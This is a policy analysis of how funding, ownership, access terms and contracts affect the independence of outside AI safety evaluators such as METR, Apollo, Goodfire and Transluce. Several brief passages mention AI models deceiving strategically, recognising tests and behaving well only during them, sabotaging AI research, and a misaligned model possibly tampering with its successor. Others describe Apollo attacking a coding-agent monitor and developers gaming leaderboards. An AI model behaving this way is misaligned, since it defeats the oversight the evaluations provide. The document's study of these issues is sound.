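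Leyden examined 23 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered an app market, and compared the iPhone apps in each market with similar apps in Google's store. On average, Apple's entry reduced the number of new competitors by 23% and moved existing apps from free to paid. But many markets showed no clear effect, and others moved in opposite directions. Prices rose by $0.65 when Apple built a feature into its operating system and by $0.04 when it released a separate app. Most of the effect was on the apps most similar to Apple's product.

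Leyden uses Android apps as the unaffected group, but Wen and Zhu found that Android developers react when Apple enters a market. If they were still reacting after 2016, Leyden's comparison would miss part of Apple's effect. The effect on outside developers also seems to depend on which company releases the app. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that outside developers benefited after Apple released its own apps but not after Google did, which suggests that Google Photos may have been an exception even for Google.

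These results vary too much for an average from app stores to predict how in-house testing would affect evaluators. It is more useful to look at which app makers withstood competition from the platform owner. Makers of popular apps did in Wen and Zhu's study, and in the Photos study larger and more diversified app developers gained most from the extra attention. Similarly, a well-known evaluator would probably keep working on a subject after an AI developer began testing it, while a newcomer might leave. An AI developer's published tests could even increase demand for outside ones, much as Photos increased interest in photography apps. But Google left other photography apps free to respond to that interest, whereas an evaluator needs the AI developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

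The weaker app makers moved their effort elsewhere, which Wen and Zhu thought might be beneficial because many apps already did much the same thing. In evaluation, though, some duplication is valuable because it lets evaluators check each other's results. If outside biologists turned to other subjects once a developer had its own biology team, each expert might be busier, but the developer's results would go unchecked.

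### When a platform changes who gets access

Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to one's Twitter followers, relied on Twitter's data about who followed whom. Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to the data. Meerkat then vanished, according to *Friends or foes?*, an article on platform owners' entry into app makers' markets. Academics who studied social media also lost data they had relied on. The counterpart in AI would be a developer that hires or buys one evaluator and shuts out another. This comparison is closer than the one with copied products, because a developer controls access to an unreleased model as completely as Twitter controlled its data. But one case cannot show how often platform owners do this. A right of access would have let Meerkat keep the data, but Twitter could still have promoted Periscope at Meerkat's expense.

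Less drastic changes can also discourage businesses that depend on a platform. In *Disintermediation Governance and Complementor Innovation*, Han, Cai and Gu compared Amazon's sellers with those on another platform before and after Amazon introduced a new policy. Amazon's sellers launched about 9% fewer new products than the comparison suggests they would have without the policy. An evaluator might likewise invest less in new tests after a developer tightened its terms. But a seller can judge a new rule by its effect on profits, while an evaluator that cares about its mission may keep working at a loss.

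Looser rules do not always attract outsiders. O'Mahony and Karp (2022), in *From proprietary to collective governance*, followed one software development platform through four systems of governance, each with different rules on access and control. Outsiders took part more intensively as access opened, but open access did not attract them when it was unclear who led the platform. When participants had a structured process for making decisions together, outsiders contributed more and some took charge of projects. O'Mahony and Karp warn managers that opening access may not be enough to get outsiders to make real commitments.

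This suggests that a law requiring developers to admit evaluators should also make clear who decides the scope of a test and who settles disputes over redactions. Otherwise, evaluators may hesitate to hire staff and build tools for the work. The evidence comes from a single platform, but this lesson probably applies to AI evaluation too, because people in any field are reluctant to invest under unclear rules. The benefits of shared control apply less well. The outsiders on a software platform want it to succeed, so it makes sense for them to help run it, but an evaluator that helped run a developer's safety work would soon be assessing its own decisions.

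Studies of app makers and sellers provide almost no evidence about pooled funding or rotation, because these firms earn their money from customers and no rule makes them leave a platform after a set number of years.

### Favoured partners

*Power dynamics in software platform ecosystems* (Hurni, Huber and Dibbern, 2021) examined six partnerships between business software companies and the owners of their platforms. It found that owners occasionally bent the rules to favour a particular partner. Some partners sought this treatment by conforming to the owner's expectations more than they had to. The possibility of a favour was enough to make them conform, so the owner did not need to threaten them.

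Of the findings from platform research, this over-compliance by software companies bears most closely on evaluators' independence. An AI developer creates the same kind of prize when it gives one evaluator a desk in its offices while others must use the public interface. An evaluator that wanted the desk might propose only tests that suit the developer, or soften its criticism. This incentive should arise wherever deeper access is scarce and the developer decides who gets it. However, the research covered six partnerships, which is too few to show how common such behaviour is. The software companies were also adapting their products and conduct, not concealing anything from the public.

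If rules required a developer to publish the conditions for each level of access and admit every evaluator that met them, an evaluator would gain less by pleasing the developer.

### Whether working with several platforms helped

The evidence on multi-homing comes mainly from a few detailed histories. *Responding to platform owner moves* (Kude and Huber, 2024) followed four partnerships between business software makers and platform owners from 2007 to 2021. It recorded 21 occasions when the owner weakened its partner's position, such as by withdrawing a resource or releasing a competing product, and traced how the partner responded.

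Some partners expanded onto other platforms, which could be very expensive but made them less dependent on the owner and better able to withstand its next move. Others gradually offered a wider range of products on the same platform, which also made them more resilient and cost less. A third group insisted on the old arrangement. They could win back their former position, but they became more dependent on the owner and more vulnerable to its next move.

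*Power Dynamics in Transaction Platforms* describes how an education company survived for a decade in a similar position, depending on Google for both its visitors and its advertising income. The company at first complied closely with Google's rules, and later spread its business across other platforms and products. Because the study was designed to explain a survival, it provides no evidence about companies that did the same and failed.

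The wider empirical literature is also mostly qualitative. *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurship* (2024), a systematic review, narrowed 726 search results to 48 articles on people whose businesses depend on a platform. Of these, 30 were empirical: 19 used only qualitative methods, such as case studies and interviews, nine were quantitative, and two used both. Qualitative work is well suited to tracing a company's choices over 14 years, but it can rarely establish how much difference a strategy made. For example, a company that has the resources to work with several platforms may be stronger to begin with, and might have survived on one.

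Multi-homing therefore looks useful but unproven. Small firms rarely diversify even within one platform. In the Photos study, 85% of the app makers worked in a single category. For an evaluator, doing more kinds of work for the same developer is cheaper than multi-homing and would protect it if the developer took one kind of test in-house. It would not protect the evaluator if the developer disliked a report and ended the whole relationship, and the evaluator would then lose more work.

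## Who pays evaluators and what they sell

Donors, governments and investors fund evaluators, and some evaluators are also paid by the developers they test. Several also sell products, and in 2026 OpenAI considered buying one of the companies that evaluate its models. Research on app makers and online sellers is little help in deciding who should pay an evaluator.

### Funders behind the system cards

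When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that describes how the model did in safety tests. A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations responsible for them and to those organisations' funders. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they had helped to evaluate.

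Money for the outside evaluations came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some concentration would arise even if funders were assigned to evaluators at random, but the study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

This result rules out luck, but it is less alarming than it may sound because donors don't choose at random. Few foundations care about AI risk, and those that do tend to support several groups working on it. The concentration matters if one funder's change of mind could weaken many evaluators at once, or if the funders have ties to developers, but the comparison with chance doesn't test either possibility.

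The study's main limit is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. The missing information probably isn't random. Charities often name their donors, while a commercial tester may have signed a contract that keeps its fee secret. In OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, for example, the terms themselves are confidential. The study may therefore understate how much developers pay. System cards also include only the evaluations that developers chose to cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developer reports with 248 evaluations by outside researchers, and found that the outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. So the figure of 68% describes the evidence that developers present with their models, and is a poor guide to how much testing outsiders do on their own.

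Influence over tests is concentrated too. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) mapped links between benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), their authors and the authors' institutions. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. The study also estimated each benchmark's authority and calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.89, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean one party has almost everything. In the study's simulation, concentration fell when new benchmarks arrived faster, so funding new evaluators might help even if each is small.

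Disclosure would be the easiest improvement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and want staff to wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. Evaluators have also proposed their own standards. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover pay that depends on results and the recusal of evaluators with conflicts of interest.

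### Fees, donations and free computing

OpenAI pays outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but commercial testers also want to be hired again. OpenAI could pay in full for an unfavorable report and then hire a different assessor for its next model without breaking its promise.

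METR avoids this problem by relying mostly on donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), several foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. It also commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

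Donations are a larger source of income than one might expect. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that relies on an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, the large foundation Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. METR raised nearly four times that amount in half a year, although its commitments may be spread over several years. An evaluator with that much funding can afford to lose a client, but it would be risky to assume that ten others could raise as much.

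METR's remaining material tie to developers is the free computing they give it. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several developers continued to provide it even when no evaluation was under way. A developer could stop at any time, but METR could then pay for computing on released models if its donors were willing to fund it. Donors can't buy METR access to unreleased models, so its dependence on developers for that access threatens its independence more than the free computing does.

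Some donors to evaluators also have ties to AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also supported METR. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which helped Apollo get started, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*.

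These links are indirect, and the three investors may have changed their holdings since 2021. Donors to AI safety groups presumably also want to hear about dangers, including at companies they partly own. Still, a ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover the developers' shareholders, and a shareholder can have more at stake in a bad report than most employees do. Pooled funding from developers would remove this tie only if evaluators also gave up their private donors.

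### Apollo's monitoring product

Apollo Research began with philanthropic support and did some contract work. It developed tests for deception under a contract with the UK AI Security Institute, and it looked for ways to misuse OpenAI's service for customising models before OpenAI released it. In January 2026, Apollo left the nonprofit that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round.

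Apollo took some precautions. It set up a separate product team and still funds its governance work and part of its research through philanthropy. It also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised OpenAI. Independent directors can raise concerns internally, but with one seat in three, or two in six, they can't outvote the rest of the board.

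The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents as they write software and can stop them. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* puts Watcher's use at trillions of tokens a month (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word) and names growing technology firms and multinational companies as its users. Sales to such customers could make Apollo less dependent on developers, much as the business software makers in Kude and Huber's study became more resilient by widening their range. But Apollo also said it would first seek customers among companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and the companies whose models it tests are at the frontier of both.

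The product also creates a less familiar conflict. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, in September 2026 Apollo attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring coding agents to find its weaknesses, after a similar pilot with Anthropic. So Apollo looks for faults in monitoring systems while selling its own, Watcher. Finding many faults might make companies more inclined to buy Watcher, while finding few might make OpenAI more inclined to invite Apollo back. These opposing incentives may not cancel out. Apollo could also use what it learns about a developer's monitoring to improve Watcher, which gives the developer a legitimate reason to limit what it shows.

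Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI more than with any other developer. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 entries for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI, three Anthropic and one Meta. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. Because OpenAI accounts for three-quarters of this work, it is in the position of the dominant client in the earlier example, where the evaluator had reason to soften its reports on that client but not on the others.

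Apollo's findings might make a reader suspect that this has happened, but only a back-check on the same model versions could settle the matter. In its summaries for recent OpenAI models, Apollo mostly concludes that catastrophic scheming is unlikely or no likelier than before. It found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model it had studied, and that Meta's Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model before it. The models may really have differed, since Apollo tested them at different times and stages of development. Apollo also published uncomfortable findings about OpenAI, such as that GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed humans at sabotaging AI research.

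Apollo is one of several AI safety companies that sell something. *The case for AGI safety products*, written at Apollo, lists Goodfire, Irregular and Gray Swan among the companies that build safety tools or services. Of the four groups that OpenAI admitted for embedded assessments in November 2026, METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Apollo and Goodfire have investors.

### Goodfire and Accenture

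Goodfire makes tools for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in a $50 million round announced in April 2025, so a company part-owned by Anthropic now examines models at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. If the shareholding influenced Goodfire at all, one might expect it to make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI. The more pressing worry comes from OpenAI's side.

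According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and the description supports that view. Helping engineers fix a model can make it safer, perhaps more so than a critical report would. But an outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's models are safe learns less from a consultant than from an evaluator who writes mainly for the public. If Goodfire later assessed a training run it had helped debug, it would also be judging its own work.

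Accenture has a larger stake in the success of the company it evaluates. It receives a fee from Anthropic, uses Claude Code heavily, and sells Claude to other businesses. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude so those employees could help clients adopt it. Accenture could lose consulting work if its evaluation frightened business customers away from Claude, even if Anthropic did nothing in response.

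The three remedies would do little about this. Under pooled funding, Accenture would still earn money when its clients adopted Claude. A law could guarantee its access without affecting that income. Rotation would end its time as evaluator but not the sales partnership. A recusal rule would address the problem directly by barring evaluators from assessing developers whose products they sell. Accounting firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. In AI, recusal would leave fewer evaluators to choose from, since large consulting companies with enough technical staff tend to have such partnerships.

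There is no public evidence that Accenture or Goodfire has softened a finding, but both arrangements are too new to have a record that anyone could check.

### When developers try to buy evaluators

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been about four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.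 Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire declined the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable without it.

Goodfire stayed independent, but an offer can affect an evaluator even if it refuses. Founders and employees who own shares now know that a company they assess may be willing to make them very rich. They can see without any hint from OpenAI that a hostile report could end its interest in buying Goodfire. As in Emerson's point about unused power, the chance of a sale gives OpenAI influence whether or not it makes another offer. A nonprofit like METR has no shares to sell, although a developer can still hire its staff.

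The Information reported in *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. OpenAI wanted to build a cybersecurity business, so it had an ordinary commercial reason for the purchase. A developer that buys a firm for its skills can reduce the supply of independent experts even if it isn't trying to silence a critic.

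Scale AI sells developers data for training their models, and it also ranks models with private tests. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta. The deal soon led Google and OpenAI, both customers, to cut back their work with Scale. When one developer buys a stake in an evaluator, the others may stop trusting it with their secrets, and the field can lose a shared evaluator even if its methods and most of its staff stay the same.

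None of the three remedies prevents such a purchase. An evaluator could forbid developers to own its shares, or legislators could deny recognition to any evaluator that a developer partly owns. Either rule would make evaluation companies less attractive to investors, who often hope to sell to a large technology firm.

### Selling training data and ranking the results

Scale had a conflict of interest before Meta invested, because it both supplied data to AI companies and ranked their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article on companies that do both, points out that customers such as OpenAI also appeared in Scale's rankings. A company in this position could design its tests around what its customers' models do well. The article proposes that evaluators publish a statement of their financial incentives and separate the two businesses internally.

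The article also tested whether bias could arise when everyone acts in good faith. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two imaginary data companies. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. One small model was trained on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then both responded to 805 new queries. GPT-4o and Claude judged the responses, with no financial reason to favour either side.

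GPT-4o chose the small model trained on its own answers over the one trained on Claude's in 50.7% of cases, while Claude chose that same model in only 39.1%. On the rating scale used by chatbot rankings, GPT-4o put the model trained on its own answers 7 points ahead, and Claude put the one trained on its own answers 81 points ahead. The result therefore depended heavily on which company's model was the judge. The experiment cannot show how biased each judge was, because nobody knows which small model was better. If the correct win rate for the model trained on Claude's answers was 61%, all the error was GPT-4o's. Human experts may also differ less in their preferences than two language models do.

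Changing who pays would not be enough to remove such a bias. People who wrote a model's training data may sincerely prefer answers like their own, even if a neutral fund pays for the ranking.

### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, much as game results determine a chess player's. Developers advertised high rankings, and investors and journalists followed them.

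*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It is the source of the figure of 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Luck can play a large part in such testing. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points.

The paper also found that developers received very unequal amounts of data. The Arena showed some models to visitors more often than others, and a developer could collect the requests that came to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%.

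To measure how much this data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resembles the Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers found no such gain on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena visitors like without becoming more capable overall.

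The Arena's operators disputed much of this. They said that any provider could submit models for private testing, that they had described the policy publicly in 2024, and that a developer who submits fewer variants has not been treated unfairly. They objected that the 112% figure came from a test with an AI judge, not from votes on the Arena. They added that released models keep collecting new votes, which correct a lucky early score. By their count, 40.9% of the models on the ranking were open, far more than a figure in the paper implied.

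The reply about new votes holds over months, but a developer gets most of its publicity in the first few days. The objection about ArenaHard limits what the figure proves, but the concern remains, since a developer that trains on the Arena's requests would probably do better on the Arena too. An equal right to submit variants also favours companies that can afford to build dozens of them. However, several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same ranking.

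Shortly before the paper appeared, visitors discovered that the version of Llama 4 near the top of the ranking was not the one Meta had released. The operators said Meta had not met their expectations, and they tightened their policy. They later promised to revise how the Arena selects models for contests. The Arena also became a company. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses that September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

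Private testing on the Arena began while it was still an academic project. Even without fees, the operators had a reason to want good relations with developers, since a ranking without the best-known models would attract few visitors. Now that developers are also paying customers, the Arena depends on them for both models and money. Singh and colleagues recommended, in substance, a rule that providers must publish the score of every variant they submit. This would help with the private testing regardless of who pays the operators.

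### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers could not train on them. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

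On the same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about that support. In January 2025, after an online post drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch said that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

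Later that month, Epoch stated in a fuller account that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, as a further check. In April, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems. The released model was not the one from December, OpenAI had let its model use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

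No one has produced evidence that OpenAI misused its access. The damage came from the secrecy, which led the public to believe that the December score came from problems OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI had paid for the test, had the questions and answers, and had a contract that delayed disclosure, which are the three things that can compromise an evaluation. Pooled funding would have removed the payment and probably the ownership that came with it. Mandated access to models would have made no difference, because Epoch's problem was OpenAI's access to the test.

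Epoch AI now commits, as a general policy set out in *Support us*, to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It still works for companies, charges them at least as much as industry consultants would, and spends the profit on its mission, mainly on public research. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. These holdings give Epoch a small stake in the success of the whole industry, which neither rotation nor a change of client would remove. Epoch discloses the holdings, so readers can take them into account.

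### How private questions reach the developer

Even a benchmark that no developer has paid for can leak as soon as an evaluator uses it. The leading companies rarely let anyone take a copy of a model, so the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers. The questions arrive as readable text, and the system may keep a record of them and the model's answers. The developer can often tell from the account who sent the questions.

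The evaluator doesn't send the correct answers, but this only partly protects the questions. A developer could pay experts to solve them, or train a model on similar ones. It could do this without planning to cheat, for instance if an automatic process selected difficult requests from the logs for later training. To measure progress fairly, evaluators need to ask successive models the same questions, and each repetition gives the developer another chance to record them.

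Disclosing test questions on dangerous subjects can do more than spoil the test. A question about how to produce a pathogen may itself contain information that the evaluator would rather not share. A developer that sees the tests for deception learns what the evaluator looks for, and a model that has learned to recognise those tests may behave well only during them.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides' privacy, and that current methods protect the evaluator's particularly badly. Developers have spent much more effort keeping their models secret from evaluators than keeping evaluators' tests secret from themselves, as one would expect if developers usually set the terms.

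The simplest protection is a developer's promise not to store the evaluator's requests or the model's answers. OpenAI says it has given some assessors this arrangement, called *zero data retention*. The evaluator usually cannot check that the promise is kept, and its questions still pass through the developer's machines. An evaluator can also use an ordinary customer account under another name, but this works only for models already on sale and may break the terms of service.

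Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot easily read. A developer could load its encrypted model there, an evaluator could load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's maker and the software that controls the sealed area. Cryptographic methods can process questions without decrypting them, but they require so much more computing that they are hard to use with the largest models.

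An evaluator can also write new questions for each test and retire the old ones. This works with any developer and needs no permission, but it is expensive when an expert needs days to write each question. It is cheaper to keep a small reserve of unused questions for comparison. If a model does much better on questions its developer could have recorded than on unused ones of the same difficulty, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak. The comparison uses up the reserve, at least with that developer, so the evaluator has to keep finding money for new questions.

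## The terms on which developers let evaluators in

An evaluator that tests a model from outside has to worry about who keeps its test questions. One that works in the developer's offices has to agree with the developer on much more, including which systems its staff may open, which employees they may talk to and what they may publish afterwards. Before September 2026, developers had made few such agreements, and only for single projects. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like an employee's, and by mid-November both companies had put some terms in writing.

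### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for competitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic offered evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

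"Employee-like" is vague, because a salesperson sees little of what a safety researcher sees. Amodei's comparison with the risk assessors is more precise, and outsiders can hold Anthropic to it more easily.

Nobody outside the companies can enforce either pledge. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too closely tied to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

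A developer can revoke the access of any evaluator it admits voluntarily. Banks, which Amodei cited as a precedent, can't remove their government supervisors. A voluntary evaluator can't make a developer do anything, but it can publish its findings if its contract allows, so much depends on the publication terms.

### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators responded to the pledges within days. On September 18, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out five conditions for embedded evaluation to be credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The conditions were:

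- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
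- **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits and includes funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture would fail the letter's independence condition because it does other business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Few organisations that meet the letter's conditions could match that, so a strict independence rule would also exclude some of the largest investors in evaluation.

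The letter cites AEF-1, an earlier standard from the Forum, as an example of how to write down such conditions. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the standard's early users.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for giving outside evaluators access equivalent to an employee's. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. The paper argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model already in use inside the company might, for example, tamper with its successor.

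Under its general rules, Apollo Research also removes from an evaluation anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the company being evaluated, and turns down work that would misrepresent its results. The second rule would give Apollo a stated reason to withdraw if a developer's redactions left a report misleading. The first rule applies to individuals, so it doesn't address Apollo's own interest in selling Watcher.

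Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, divide an embedded assessment into seven choices: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, on what terms, how to publish and whom to alert to serious problems. They recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt. Two of the researchers also signed the open letter, so it isn't surprising that the paper and the letter agree on so much.

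The paper argues for a continuous presence because developers change their models and monitoring so often that a one-off review soon goes out of date. It acknowledges that evaluators who stay a long time may lose their independence. It suggests that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings, which is a milder remedy than rotation.

OpenAI also wanted assessors to test four areas and follow seven principles, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

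### The agreements compared

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October, when it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. METR would see such material and report its evidence and conclusions to the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

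In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies with the open letter's requests.

| Term | Open letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Several organisations per developer | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
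| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Time-limited and for listed reasons | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
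| Openness about limits | Evaluator can publish its access and terms | METR could disclose redactions in its autumn assessment | Apollo can explain redactions and other limits | Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals |

**Choice of evaluator and scope.** Both developers chose whom to admit. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons to screen visitors, although a company could interpret "conflict of interest" broadly enough to exclude a known critic.

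METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The agreement limits METR to that run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. Because the run is chosen by size, OpenAI has little room to pick a flattering one. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

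During its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This partly meets Charnock and colleagues' recommendation that developers explain their refusals, although OpenAI still doesn't have to give a reason.

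**Length.** A short assessment is easier for a developer to accept, but it can end before the evaluators have followed up an unexpected finding. OpenAI planned two days for METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It agreed to further visits after early drafts revealed gaps, and the work took six days in total. A contract could give evaluators the right to such extensions.

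Transluce's six weeks run from early December to mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the second project. In Hurni and colleagues' study of software partnerships, some companies complied more than they had to because they hoped for better treatment. The prospect of deeper access could have the same effect on Transluce.

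**Redaction and publication.** OpenAI's terms have improved since its 2025 contract excerpts, which gave it a right to approve publications. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. But OpenAI can still ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" from its report. That covers far more than the reasons listed in the letter, because an embedded evaluator's main advantage is seeing non-public information. METR accepted a similar term for its autumn assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. That assessment began before Anthropic announced its October terms, so the newer promise of narrow redactions may restrict Anthropic more.

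OpenAI has kept an older restriction on what evaluators can publish about unreleased models. In the 2025 excerpts, it treated a model's outputs as confidential if it had not released the model by the planned publication date. Transluce likewise can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. By Apollo's argument, these are the models that most need outside scrutiny. The complete report, including findings withheld from the public, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

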